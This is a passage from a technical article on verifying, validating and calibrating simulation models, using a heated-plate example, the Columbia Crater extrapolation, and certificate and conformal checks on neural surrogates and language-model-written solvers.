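The sign of the error can help identify its cause. Leaving out radiation would make the model too hot, because the real plate would lose more heat than the simulated one. Here the model is probably too cold, so the engineers should look for something that keeps heat in, such as a bracket that blocks part of the air flow. ASME's standard includes an example of this kind of improvement. It compares a simulated heat exchanger with measurements, then repeats the comparison after adding contact conductance, which represents how well heat crosses the joint between the fins and the tube.

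The interval depends on what counts as an input. If the engineers treat h = 100 as part of the model, they drop its share of the input uncertainty and the interval becomes −6.1 to −0.9 K. They would then conclude from the same measurements that the model is too cold. Both intervals are legitimate, but the narrower one describes the formula with h = 100. The workshop went further and fixed every parameter, and it acknowledged that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

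The root-sum-of-squares formula also fails when the simulation and the experiment share an error. Suppose the engineers compared absolute temperatures and used the same thermometer to measure the plate and the air, whose temperature is an input to the simulation. If the thermometer reads 1 K high, S and D are both 1 K too high and E does not change. The formula would still count the thermometer's uncertainty twice. ASME's standard has separate procedures for such cases.

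### Passing because of poor data

The comparison error of 3.5 K is smaller than 2u_val, which is 3.66 K. The workshop described this situation by saying that the model's error lies within the "noise level" of the other uncertainties. Many people would say that the model has passed. But it may still be 7 K too cold, and the engineers could have made passing easier by using worse sensors:

| Standard uncertainty of the sensors | u_val | Interval for the model's error | Is E within the noise? |
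|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 K | 1.56 K | −6.6 to −0.4 K | No |
| 1.0 K | 1.83 K | −7.2 to +0.2 K | Yes |
| 3.0 K | 3.37 K | −10.2 to +3.2 K | Yes |

The model "fails" with the best sensors, although they give the narrowest interval and the smallest worst case. Using a coarser grid or knowing less about h can make the model "pass", because both increase the uncertainty. A team that reports only whether E is within the noise can therefore get a better result by knowing less.

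The remedy is to compare the whole interval with the accuracy that the decision requires. The engineers allowed a model error of up to 5 K at the working load. The error could be as large as 7.2 K even at the lower test load, so they have not shown that the model is accurate enough. They have not shown that it is inadequate either, so the sensible response is to measure h more accurately.

Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, stress that the procedure estimates the model's error and is not a pass/fail test. Roache had argued in a paper for the 3rd Workshop on CFD Uncertainty Analysis that the tolerance should not be part of validation, because the same error may be acceptable for one application and not for another. The National Research Council, by contrast, includes the tolerance in its definition of validation. Roache is right that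 a measured error is useful to projects with different tolerances, but a team making a decision still needs its own tolerance, so the disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem.

### Comparing whole distributions

VVUQ 20 compares one number with another. If the plate's temperature varies from test to test, the engineers may also want to know whether the model predicts the right amount of variation. The area metric does this with cumulative curves, which show the probability that the temperature rise stays below each value. The engineers draw one curve F from the simulation and another, Sₙ, from n measurements, and find the area between them:

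d = ∫ |F(x) − Sₙ(x)| dx

The area between the two curves is in kelvin, which makes it easy to interpret, and it is zero only if the curves match everywhere. Having few measurements tends to make the model look worse. For example, if the model predicts a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 K and the engineers have a single measurement exactly at its centre, the area is still 1.2 K.

A modest difference between the averages can make the area metric hide other differences. Suppose the model predicts an average rise of 80.5 K with a standard deviation of 1.5 K, while many real tests average 84.0 K with a standard deviation of 3 K. The area is 3.51 K. It would have been 3.50 K if the model had predicted the variation perfectly, so the metric barely changes even though the predicted standard deviation is half the real one.

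Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022), in *On the Application of the Area Metric to Validation Exercises*, found the same problem in an ASME example that compares simulations with tests of ten nominally identical beams. The area was 1.3 mm, equal to the difference between the average deflections. When they replaced the whole simulated distribution with a single run, the area hardly changed. They propose centring both curves on the same average, measuring the area that remains, and adding it to the difference between the averages. For the plate this gives 3.5 + 1.2 = 4.7 K. Reporting the two parts separately is more informative, because a wrong average and a wrong spread have different causes.

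The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For a single output, it equals the area between the cumulative curves, as *Neural Inference Functions for Margins for Time Series Copula Models* (2026) notes. Unlike that area, it extends to several outputs at once, but *Fast Bayesian equipment condition monitoring via simulation based inference* (2026) warns that it then becomes a poor measure unless there are a great many samples. The error in the estimate shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d) for n samples and d outputs, so with ten outputs, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many samples. The distance is also sensitive to outliers. If one sensor reading in 20 is wrong by 40 K, it can add 2 K to the distance.

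### Measures based on probability

Another approach is to calculate the probability that the model's error is within the tolerance. *Quantitative model validation techniques* (2012) discusses one such measure, the reliability metric, alongside the area metric. If the engineers use the VVUQ 20 interval to represent their belief about the model's error at the test load as a normal distribution, the probability that the error is below 5 K is 79%. With the 3 K sensors it falls to 67%, and with the 0.3 K sensors it rises to 83%. Here, worse data make the model look less trustworthy, as they should. However, the probability depends heavily on the tolerance, so anyone can raise it by choosing a looser one.

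A Bayesian comparison calculates how probable the measurement was under each of several models. Suppose the engineers suspect that a bracket lowers h to 95, which would give a rise of 84.2 K. With the uncertainty of 1.83 K for both models, the measured 84.0 K is about six times as probable under the bracket model as under the original one, a ratio called the Bayes factor. With the 3 K sensors the ratio would be only 1.7, so the data could hardly distinguish the models.

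Bayes factors also penalise vague predictions. A reading of 84 K is consistent with a model that gives equal probability to any rise between 50 and 110 K, but it is twice as probable under the original model, even though that model's prediction was off by 3.5 K.

A Bayes factor only compares how well two models predict the data, and both may predict it badly. Roy and Oberkampf leave Bayes factors out of their survey because they want a measure of the distance between model and data. If the engineers in this example thought of the bracket only after they saw 84.0 K, that measurement is not independent evidence for it, and they need to remove the bracket and test again.

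### Combining many comparisons

Most experiments produce many measurements, and looking at each separately can mislead. ASME's *Multivariate Metric for Validation* (VVUQ 20.1, 2024) combines them into one number. If the uncertainties are independent, the calculation divides each comparison error by its own uncertainty, squares the results and adds them. For example, if four sensors on the plate each show E = −3.5 K with an uncertainty of 1.83 K, the sum is 14.6, whereas uncertainty alone would produce about 4. Together, the four sensors are strong evidence against the model, even though each would pass on its own.

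But those uncertainties are not independent. An error in q or h would shift the prediction at all four points together, and the numerical error probably would too. If only the sensors' own errors are independent, the sum drops to 4.7, about what uncertainty alone would produce, and the four sensors provide little more information than one would. VVUQ 20.1 can include shared uncertainties, and leaving them out can reverse the conclusion.

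The method takes the square root of the sum and divides it by a reference value that depends on the number of comparisons. Eça, Kerkvliet and Toxopeus (2025), in *Validation Tools for the Assessment of Modelling Errors*, apply it to the lift, drag and pitching moment of an aircraft wing section at nine angles, both separately and together. They explain that a ratio below 1 means the differences are, overall, within the validation uncertainty. Poor data can therefore still make the agreement look better, because larger uncertainties lower the ratio. To address this, plasma physicists also report a figure for the number and precision of the measurements, as the section on fusion describes.

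Any combined score also depends on the weight given to each quantity. *A joint error metric for scoring CFD against wind tunnel data* (2026) covers a workshop that compares simulations of air flow around cars. The wind tunnel supplies pressures at about 200 points, air speeds at hundreds more, and three overall figures for drag, lift and pitching moment. An error of 0.05 in a pressure cannot simply be added to an error of 0.005 in drag, so the paper scales each quantity by how widely the participants' results vary. A given error therefore counts for more where the simulations mostly agree. This is reasonable for ranking participants, but agreement among simulations is not evidence that they are accurate, and a designer who cares only about drag should look at drag alone.

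The workshop scores each simulation on two configurations of the car and on the difference between them. A designer choosing between the two configurations needs to know the difference, as with the sizes of tibial tray.

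## Calibrating the model and predicting beyond the tests

The plate warmed by 84.0 K in the validation experiment, but the program had predicted 80.5 K. An obvious fix is to lower the heat-transfer coefficient, h, until the two agree. In the formula, this means lowering h from 100 to 8,000/84, or 95.2 W/m²K. This calibration raises the predicted warming at the working load of 12,000 W/m² from 120 K to 126 K, still under the 130 K limit.

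The formula now matches the experiment exactly, as it would even if its physics were wrong. Other explanations match it just as well:

| Why the plate reached 84 K | Rise at 8,000 W/m² | Rise at 12,000 W/m² |
|---|---|---|
| The air flow is weaker than expected, so h is 95.2 at every load | 84 K | 126 K |
| A hot part nearby warms the air by 4 K | 84 K | 124 K |
| The fan slows down as the machine heats up, so h is 95.2 at the test load and 90 at the working load | 84 K | 133 K |

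Testing at another load would help, because at 4,000 W/m² the weak air flow would give 42 K and the hot neighbour 44 K. But if the fan slows down only above the test temperature, detecting that would require a hotter test.

Calibration is often unavoidable, and it is acceptable as long as someone then checks the calibrated model against new data. Climate modellers also tune their models, but they have particular trouble finding such data, for reasons given in a later section.

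### Physical parameters and tuning parameters

In *Learning about Physical Parameters*, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) distinguish physical parameters, which have a meaning outside the model, such as the strength of gravity, from tuning parameters, which are only there to make the model fit. A physical parameter has a true value that calibration can miss badly, whereas a tuning parameter has no true value apart from the one that works best.

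Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, give an example in which someone throws a ball downwards at 1 m/s from a height of eight metres, records its position for one second, and estimates gravity with a formula that ignores air resistance. Gravity in the example is 10 m/s², but the best-fitting value is 7.41, because the fit treats air drag as weaker gravity. For this ball, 7.41 gives better predictions than the true value, putting the ball about 0.2 m too low after one second instead of 1.5 m. But 7.41 would be a poor choice for a heavy steel ball, which the air hardly slows.

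Likewise, the engineers can use 95.2 for another plate in the same air flow if it is the first plate's real heat-transfer coefficient, but not if it compensates for the effect of a hot part nearby.

### Allowing for a wrong model

Lowering h to 95.2 blames the whole error on h. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, proposed a method that allows for the model being wrong as well. In its usual form,

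z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is a measurement made under conditions x, and η(x, θ) is the model's output under those conditions with the best values of its parameters, θ. The term δ(x) is the model discrepancy, and ε is the measurement error. For the plate, x is the heat load and θ is h.

The analyst first expresses their beliefs about θ and δ before seeing the data as probability distributions, called priors. Bayes' rule then combines the priors with the measurements to give updated distributions, called posteriors. The discrepancy can vary with conditions, so its prior has to cover a whole function. Kennedy and O'Hagan used a Gaussian process, which also serves as an emulator for slow codes, and centred it on zero so that it favours neither overprediction nor underprediction. Li and Xiong list applications from spot welding to climate prediction, and *Calibration and Sensitivity*, a chapter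 of an online textbook, describes the framework as canonical.

The plate shows how the method works. The engineers' separate measurements of the air flow gave h a standard uncertainty of 1.6%, or 1.28 K in the temperature rise, and the sensors have one of 1.0 K. Suppose the engineers also think that the formula itself could easily be wrong by 3 K, and leave out the power meter for simplicity. The formula gives 80 K and the measurement is 84 K, so there are 4 K to explain. Bayes' rule divides them in proportion to the squares of the uncertainties, which are 1.64, 9 and 1:

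| Prior uncertainty of the discrepancy | Attributed to h | Attributed to the discrepancy | Attributed to the sensors | New value of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 K | 0.6 K | 3.1 K | 0.3 K | 99.3 |
| 0.5 K | 2.3 K | 0.3 K | 1.4 K | 97.2 |

In the second row, the engineers trust the formula to within about half a kelvin, so the same measurement changes their estimate of h much more. Repeating the test a thousand times would almost remove the sensor error, but the priors would still determine how the rest of the 4 K is divided between h and the discrepancy.

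O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, shows that this difficulty is general. For any parameter value, however silly, the model's output plus the discrepancy matches reality perfectly if the discrepancy is defined as reality minus that output. Unlimited measurements would show how the real system behaves within the tested range, but not which part of that behaviour comes from the parameter and which from the discrepancy. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable.

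Several parameters can also compensate for one another, which modellers call equifinality. The 84 K rise would fit equally well if h were exactly 100 and the power meter read 5% low, so that the heater actually supplied 8,400 W/m². Both explanations give the same prediction for every test that uses this heater and meter. But with a different heat source in service that actually supplies 12,000 W/m², the predicted rise is 120 K if the meter was faulty and 126 K if h is lower.

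One response is to keep every parameter value the data do not rule out. In history matching, a popular alternative to Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, the analyst discards values whose predictions are too far from the measurements, often by more than three standard uncertainties. With standard uncertainties of 3 K for the discrepancy and 1 K for the sensors, the engineers would keep every value of h from about 86 to 107, which gives rises between 112 and 140 K at the working load. That range is too wide to help with the decision, but it fairly reflects how little the engineers can learn from one test when the formula may be off by several kelvin.

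*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends including a discrepancy term when the errors left after calibration form a smooth pattern as the test conditions change. But the lack of a visible pattern is a poor reason to leave the term out. No pattern can appear with a single test condition, and O'Hagan warns that even a very simple example can take a lot of data before any curvature shows.

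### The simple machine

That example, which O'Hagan studied with Brynjarsdottir in the 2014 paper, is a machine that turns effort, x, into work, y. The model assumes that work is proportional to effort:

y = βx

The real machine loses some of the effort to friction and other causes, and follows

y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The physical parameter β is the machine's efficiency when the effort is small, and its true value is 0.65. At an effort of 4, the model with the true β predicts 2.6, but the real machine produces 2.17.

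If an analyst ignores the discrepancy and fits a straight line to noisy measurements, the estimate of β depends on where the measurements are. O'Hagan gives these results, with standard deviations after the ± signs:

| Measurements | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
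| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

Collecting more data makes the analyst more confident in the wrong estimate. With 91 measurements between 2 and 6, the estimate is 17 standard deviations from the true value. The analyst would report an efficiency of 0.528 with an uncertainty of about 1%, and nothing in the statistics would look wrong.

Adding a flexible discrepancy term, with a Gaussian process centred on zero, partly fixes this. The posterior distribution for β becomes much wider and no longer tightens around a wrong value as data accumulate, but it still misses 0.65. Li and Xiong quote the 2014 paper's estimates for 31 measurements, alongside their own:

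| Treatment of the discrepancy | Estimate of β (true value 0.65) |
|---|---|
| Best straight-line fit with no discrepancy | 0.566 |
| Flexible discrepancy | 0.535 |
| Flexible discrepancy plus knowledge of its shape | 0.641 |
| Li and Xiong, discrepancy averaging zero over the whole range | 0.574 |
| Li and Xiong, discrepancy averaging zero for x below 1 | 0.629 |

The flexible term alone gives a central estimate further from the truth than ignoring the discrepancy does. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan improved the estimate by adding knowledge about friction. They constrained the Gaussian process so that the discrepancy is zero and flat at zero effort and is falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5.

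Li and Xiong object that such precise conditions are hard to obtain in practice. Their own method gives the estimate of 0.629 using only a weaker judgement, that the straight line is nearly right at low effort. They also recover exactly 0.65, but only by using an average discrepancy calculated from the true answer, which no real analyst would have. Their default setting, which assumes no particular knowledge, barely improves on the straight line. Both methods therefore support the conclusion that the data cannot replace knowledge of how the model is wrong.

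Within the tested range of efforts, from 0 to 4, the flexible term gives good predictions that improve with more data. At an effort of 6, more data don't help, because they all come from below 4. O'Hagan found the prediction there still acceptable, with a wide interval, but predictions get worse further out. The flexible term is a Gaussian process centred on zero, so it returns to zero far from the data and leaves only the calibrated straight line.

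Even with the true parameter value, the model can predict poorly beyond the data. At an effort of 6, the real machine produces 3.0, but the straight line gives 3.4 with the best-fitting slope of 0.565 and 3.9 with the true slope of 0.65. Predicting beyond the data requires both the right efficiency and a good account of the friction, and O'Hagan calls obtaining the second "seriously challenging".

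In another of O'Hagan's examples, an object heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium does. The true peak is 12.2 degrees and the true initial heating rate is 10, but the model represents the cooling incorrectly. When calibrated with 91 measurements from early in the heating, the model predicts a peak of 19.4 and the estimated heating rate is 10.6. When calibrated with measurements that extend past the peak, it predicts a peak of 11.9, but the estimated rate is 12.8. The early measurements gave the better parameter estimate and the worse prediction, so an analyst can't use success at one as evidence of success at the other.

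### What justifies a prediction outside the tests

Physics already tested thoroughly elsewhere partly justifies the engineers' prediction at the plate's working load. Heat in equals heat out at any load, and the law for radiation holds far beyond these temperatures. If a fan drives the air, h depends mainly on the air speed, so it should hardly change between the two loads. This favours the simple formula, but the theory of air flow does not cover a fan that slows down when its motor gets hot. The engineers should therefore go through the model part by part, ask what could change between the test and the use, and look for evidence about each change. The weakest part is usually an approximation fitted to data, like the formulas for aluminium in the rod impact.

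Tests on both sides of the intended use are stronger evidence because the analyst can then interpolate. If the engineers tested the plate at 8,000 and 14,000 W/m² and the model was accurate at both, a large error at 12,000 would require unusual behavior in between. With several inputs, the combinations matter too. Tests at high load in cool air and at low load in hot air do not cover high load in hot air, even though each value is within its tested range.

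If tests at several conditions show how the model's error changes, an analyst can extrapolate the trend. Roy and Oberkampf fit a curve to the errors from the tests, extend the curve and its uncertainty to the conditions of use, and widen the predicted range by the result. This is sounder than assuming that the error stays the same, but it relies on the trend continuing. It also needs tests at more than one load, and the engineers have tested the plate at only one.

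Other justifications for predicting beyond the tests are much weaker. The simple machine example shows that a close fit within the tested range is weak evidence. A record of safe use is evidence only about conditions like those in the record, and a model that has always erred on the safe side may stop doing so under new conditions.

### Columbia and the Crater equation

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, as the shuttle returned through the atmosphere, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) published its report that August.

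Engineers at Boeing, a NASA contractor, worked through the weekend after the launch to estimate the damage. From films of the strike, they estimated that the foam was travelling at about 750 feet per second and measured either 20 × 20 × 2 inches or 20 × 16 × 6 inches. The board later called these estimates remarkably accurate. The engineers used an equation called Crater to work out how deep the foam might have gone into the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat.

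Crater began in 1966 as an equation for the pits that tiny meteoroids make in spacecraft. Engineers adapted it to the shuttle's tiles between 1979 and 1985 and compared it with tests that fired small pieces of ice and foam at single tiles instead of groups of tiles as installed. The largest piece was 3 cubic inches. Nobody tested larger pieces because nobody believed one could hit the shuttle. The board's best estimate of the foam's volume was 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times that of the largest test piece, and the larger of Boeing's two estimates was 640 times that of the test piece.

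The equation shows how much the answer depended on extrapolation. For a projectile of length L and diameter d, with everything else the same, the depth of the hole is proportional to

L^0.45 × d^0.55

The test cylinders were at most 3 inches long and 3/8 inch across, and the analysts modeled the foam as a cylinder 20 inches long and 6 inches across. The formula therefore predicts a hole about 11 times as deep as the largest test cylinder would make. Engineers had checked the powers in the formula only on small projectiles. If the true power of d were 0.65 instead of 0.55, the hole would be about 30% deeper than predicted.

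Within its tested range, Crater had usually predicted more damage than the tests produced, so engineers considered it conservative. For the foam strike, it predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick. The engineers discounted this, partly because of Crater's reputation and partly because it ignored the tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. But they had seen Crater overpredict only for pieces up to 3 cubic inches. The board wrote that outside the validated limits, both Crater's precision and the direction of its error are unknown.

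Crater was also meant for tiles, but the foam had hit the front edge of the wing, which is made of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard composite. A similar equation existed for the panels, but it was meant to help designers choose the panels' thickness, and engineers had checked it in 1984 with small cylinders of ice. According to SpaceRef's transcript of a briefing, board member Dr Ride told reporters that there had been very little discussion of the panels. In July 2003, investigators fired a block of foam at a panel, making a hole about 40 cm across.

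The misuse of Crater does not fully explain the disaster. The board found that, before any analysis started, shuttle managers had said the strike posed no safety problem. It also counted three separate requests for images of the wing in orbit, which managers declined to pursue. Better software might not have changed their minds. But the engineers were applying Crater to debris 400 times the size it had been tested on, which was a good reason to want those images, and they did not fully understand how far outside its tested range they were. The accident led to NASA's standard for models and simulations, which a later section covers.

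As with Crater, NASA extrapolated beyond its tests when it certified the bolt catchers, the devices that trap pieces of the bolts when the shuttle drops its booster rockets. According to the board's findings, reprinted by Spaceflight Now, NASA relied on tests of similar but not identical catchers and did not test the hardware that flew. When the board had a few tested, they lacked the required strength. The catchers did not cause the accident, but they show that extrapolating without testing the actual hardware can pass a formal certification.

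### Margin and uncertainty

Nuclear weapons laboratories in the United States have to predict beyond their tests because the country has not set off a nuclear test explosion since 1992. They base their judgements on a comparison called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). The margin, M, is the distance between the best estimate of a quantity and the limit it must not cross. The uncertainty, U, is how far the real value could plausibly be from the best estimate. For example, the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon must release enough energy to set off the second, so the margin is the expected energy minus the minimum required. If M/U is well above 1, the weapon should work even if the errors go the wrong way. If it is below 1, the errors could exceed the margin.

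The team can use the comparison to decide whether to increase the margin by changing the design or reduce the uncertainty by learning more. But the ratio alone doesn't show what went into U. Leaving out model error raises the ratio, and setting U to one standard uncertainty instead of two doubles it. Anyone who reports M/U should therefore say which errors U includes and how likely the real value is to fall within it.

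### Whether the plate can run at 12,000 W/m²

The plate looks safe if only the inputs are treated as uncertain. The predicted rise is 120 K, and the largest of 59 random runs averages about 125 K. The margin M is 10 K and the uncertainty U, taken as two standard uncertainties of 2.3 K, is 4.6 K, so M/U is 2.2. But *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) criticises this kind of calculation in applied mathematics because it carries the input uncertainty through to the result and makes no allowance for faults in the model.

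The validation experiment put the model's error at 8,000 W/m² between −7.2 and +0.2 K, with a best estimate of −3.5 K, so the real plate is probably hotter than predicted. To use this at the working load, the engineers have to assume something about how the error changes with the load. The program's prediction for 12,000 W/m² on the finest grid is 120.75 K, and subtracting the error gives these ranges:

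| Assumed change in the model's error | Range for the real rise at 12,000 W/m² | Below 130 K? |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 120.6 to 127.9 K | Yes |
| It grows in proportion to the rise | 120.5 to 131.5 K | Not shown |
| It grows with the square of the rise | 120.4 to 136.9 K | Not shown |

A lower h changes every temperature by the same percentage, so proportional growth is the natural assumption if that is the cause. The best estimate is then 126.0 K, which leaves a margin of 4.0 K. The uncertainty is 5.5 K, so M/U is 0.7. The plate is probably safe, but the engineers have not shown that it is.

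Someone keen to approve the plate could narrow the range by assuming that the heater and air flow have exactly the same errors in service as in the test. The measured 84.0 K would then already include those errors, leaving only the sensor error and a range of 123 to 129 K, just under the limit. If the machine's heat and air flow have errors of their own, the range widens to about 119 to 133 K. Neither calculation accounts for a fan that slows down in the heat.

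The engineers could restrict the load to 11,400 W/m², which keeps the top of the range below 130 K even if the error grows with the square of the rise. This 5% reduction requires no new hardware, so it is a reasonable stopgap, although it would not protect against a large drop in h.

They could also redesign the plate's cooling. Raising h by 10% would lower the top of the proportional range to about 120 K. This would take roughly 13% more air speed in turbulent flow or 21% more in smooth flow. The old test would then be weaker evidence because it used the old air flow.

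The best choice is to test the plate at 12,000 W/m², inside the machine and in the air flow it will have in service. This avoids extrapolating the load and removes the uncertainty about h. The remaining uncertainties, 1.0 K from the sensors and 1.2 K from the power meter, combine to about 1.6 K. The engineers should write down the acceptance criterion before they start. With a margin of two standard uncertainties, they should accept a measured rise of up to about 126.9 K. Their best estimate is 126.0 K, so they should expect a close result and may prefer to speed up the fan first.

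## Checking machine-learned surrogates and AI-written solvers

The engineers could estimate the numerical error in the plate's temperature because their program has a grid to refine. To try thousands of fan speeds and bracket shapes, they might train a neural network to imitate the program. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the formula reproduces example runs. The trained network can predict the temperature in milliseconds, but it has no grid to refine, so the grid convergence index does not apply. Unlike a Gaussian-process emulator, an ordinary network also gives no error bar that widens far from the examples.

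The engineers might instead ask a language model to write the program. That program would have a grid, but perhaps nobody would read the code, and if an automated search ran it thousands of times, nobody would look at every result.

### A certificate for each answer

In *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, Dovelos (2026) proposes that a solver should return its answer with a certificate that a small separate program can check. The test problem comes from a heart treatment in which doctors destroy patches of muscle with electric pulses from a small electrode. The solver calculates the voltage throughout the muscle and blood. The quantity of interest is the impedance, the applied voltage divided by the current. Its true value in the model is 93.95 ohms.

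A small circuit shows how a certificate works. Current flows through a 1-ohm resistor and then splits between a 3-ohm and a 6-ohm resistor. The total resistance is 3 ohms, but suppose nobody can calculate it.

We first apply 1 volt and guess that half of it drops across the first resistor. This guess gives a power of 0.25/1 + 0.25/3 + 0.25/6 = 0.375 watts. A wrong guess about the voltages always gives too much power, so the true power is at most 0.375 watts and the resistance is at least 1/0.375, or 2.67 ohms.

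Next, suppose we send 1 amp through the circuit and guess that it splits evenly. The power is then 1 + 0.75 + 1.5 = 3.25 watts. A wrong guess here also gives too much power, so the resistance is at most 3.25 ohms.

The two guesses prove that the resistance is between 2.67 and 3.25 ohms, regardless of where they came from. Better guesses narrow the range. Guessing a 0.35-volt drop across the first resistor and a 65 to 35 split of the current gives a range of 2.996 to 3.003 ohms.

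Dovelos's certificate is a pair of guesses like these, a voltage and a current at every point. The checker first tests whether the voltages are exactly right on the electrode and the ground, and whether the current conserves charge, as a written specification of the problem requires. It then calculates the two bounds, allowing for its own rounding errors. It needs neither the solver's code nor the true answer. If a solver returns only voltages, a second program calculates a matching current, which takes about as much computing as the original solution. The upper bound then comes from the second program, so only the lower bound tests the solver.

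### Wrong programs that converge

Dovelos put five one-line bugs, one at a time, into a correct solver and ran each version on three grids. Every version converged, with each refinement changing the answer by less than half as much as the one before, so all five passed a grid study. The certificate exposed all five:

| Bug | Reported impedance (ohms) | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulating instead of grounded | 94.16 | Voltages break the specification |
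| Voltage applied only to the electrode's bottom face | 390.9 | Voltages break the specification |
| Muscle and blood conductivities swapped | 136.7 | Outside the proven range, 88.62–93.98 |
| Geometric weight missing from the equations | 0.393 | Outside the proven range, 40.34–93.98 |
| Factor of 2π missing from the current | 590.0 | Outside the proven range, 93.90–93.98 |

A rough estimate of the impedance would have caught only the fourth bug. The first bug put the answer just 0.2% off, and the checker found it only because the voltages on the top boundary were not zero. The error was small because that boundary is far from the electrode. With the boundary closer, the same mistake could cause a much larger error.

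A grid study can't detect such bugs because it compares a solver only with itself. It can also mislead slightly when the solver is correct. Dovelos ran FEniCSx, a widely used finite element package, on meshes without extra refinement at the electrode's corners. The grid convergence band with a safety factor of 1.25 narrowly excluded the true impedance, although a factor of 3 would have included it.

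Dovelos also tested three solvers written by language models. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a correct one in 88 lines, and the certificate proved its answer accurate to within 0.1%. Qwen 3.8, a smaller model running on a local computer, wrote the other two. One never used the boundary voltages in its equations, so it returned zero volts everywhere inside. The impedance it computed was too low by a factor of 1.5 million, yet its answers converged smoothly as the grid got finer. The other crashed without producing a number but still reported to the operating system that it had finished normally, so an automated pipeline that checked only this signal would have continued.

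Three programs are too few to estimate how often such code is wrong. Dovelos cites a benchmark of simulations with several kinds of physics, in which 39–40% of the input files that language models generated encoded the wrong equations. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Hamdi and colleagues, 2026) gave each model five attempts at each of 33 introductory finite element tasks. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 30 tasks at least once and 26 every time. The models were also asked to write tests that a correct program would pass and known faulty ones would fail, and the best at this, GPT-5, had an average success rate of 73.8%. These models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have since appeared, so the figures probably understate what language models can do now. But a model that misunderstands a problem may repeat the misunderstanding in its test, which is a good reason to want a separate checker.

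### Neural surrogates

A certificate can also check a neural network if the network predicts both the voltages and the currents. Dovelos's simplest surrogates combine basic patterns extracted from ordinary solutions, and a trained network predicts how much of each pattern to use. The first surrogate uses six voltage patterns and six current patterns, extracted from 17 solutions with different ratios of blood to muscle conductivity. The second also varies the electrode's length and uses 12 patterns of each kind, extracted from 64 solutions. A prediction takes about a millisecond and the check about a second.

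The certified intervals for the impedance were at most 0.0021% wide inside the training range and between 0.3% and 25% wide outside it. All 32 contained the true value, as is mathematically guaranteed, so a user who gets a wide interval knows not to rely on that prediction.

The first network also predicted the impedance directly as a single number. The prediction was off by up to 0.9% inside the range and by 19–140% outside it, and the certificate ruled it out at every test point. Calculating the impedance from the fields is better because the checker can test them.

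A larger network that predicted the voltage separately at every grid point had a typical error of only 0.36 millivolts on a 1-volt field. But the impedance calculated from its voltages was 98–99% too low, and the certified intervals for the impedance were more than a thousand times wider than the impedance. Some grid cells are only a nanometre thick, so an error of 0.1 millivolts across one creates a false electric field of 100,000 volts per metre. A small average error in a network's output therefore does not guarantee an accurate quantity of interest.

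Dovelos improved this network by moving its output to a mesh without long, thin cells, training it to reduce the error in energy instead of voltage, and doubling the detail it could represent in each direction. Its intervals were then 0.57–0.84% wide in all 12 tests inside the range, but they remained wide outside it. Quadrupling the number of training solutions had barely helped. A certified prediction was only about 0.4 seconds faster than a certified FEniCSx solution, whose interval was at least 200,000 times narrower. Any substantial time saving would have to come from larger problems.

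The method has so far worked on one problem, which is linear and does not change with time. The theorem behind it requires both properties, although Dovelos expects similar certificates to work for some nonlinear problems. The checker and the solver also share code for locating the boundaries, so an error in that code could go undetected. Most importantly, a certificate applies only to the stated model and does not show how well the equations describe real muscle and blood.

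### Conformal prediction

Most surrogates cannot supply a certificate, so analysts often use a statistical method called conformal prediction. The engineers would hold back, say, 24 runs of their program from the network's training and measure the size of the network's error on each. They would then sort these errors and extend an interval above and below each new prediction by the 23rd smallest error. If the new case comes from the same source as the 24, its error is equally likely to take any of the 25 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 23 is 23/25, or 92%, which meets a 90% target. This result does not depend on how the network works.

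The guarantee holds on average over cases. Suppose the air flows smoothly over the plate in nine cases out of ten and is turbulent in the tenth. The interval could cover every smooth case and no turbulent one and still cover 90% overall. Without further assumptions, no method can in general guarantee 90% coverage for each kind of case separately.

The new case must also come from the same source as the held-back ones. Dovelos tested what happens when it does not:

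| Surrogate and test conditions | Tests | Certified width | Covered by 90% conformal intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input, inside the training range | 6 | Up to 0.002% | 5 |
| One input, outside | 6 | 0.8–15% | 0 |
| Two inputs, inside | 12 | Up to 0.002% | 12 |
| Two inputs, outside | 8 | 0.3–25% | 0 |

Outside the range, the conformal intervals missed all 14 true values, because the errors there were at least nine times the intervals' half-width. The theory's guarantee does not cover such cases, but a user would see the same narrow interval inside and outside the range, with no warning that it was no longer reliable. Inside the range, the conformal intervals were about as narrow as the certified ones, so they are a reasonable choice when somebody checks that each new input resembles the held-back cases.

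### Physics-informed networks and epidemics

A physics-informed neural network is trained both to match data and to satisfy a set of equations. In *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*, Rama, Li and colleagues (2026) compared such a network with a conventional epidemic model that simulates random infections. Both used the same equations for how people become infected, recover or die.

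The first test fitted both methods to the complete weekly infection records of two invented epidemics, for which the true answers were known. The network's 90% intervals contained only 59% of the observations in one epidemic and 29% in the other, while the conventional model's contained 97% and 100%. In forecasts one to four weeks ahead, the network's intervals contained 55% and 32% of outcomes, and the conventional model's contained all of them in both epidemics. The conventional model's intervals were therefore too wide, but its forecasts had smaller errors than the network's.

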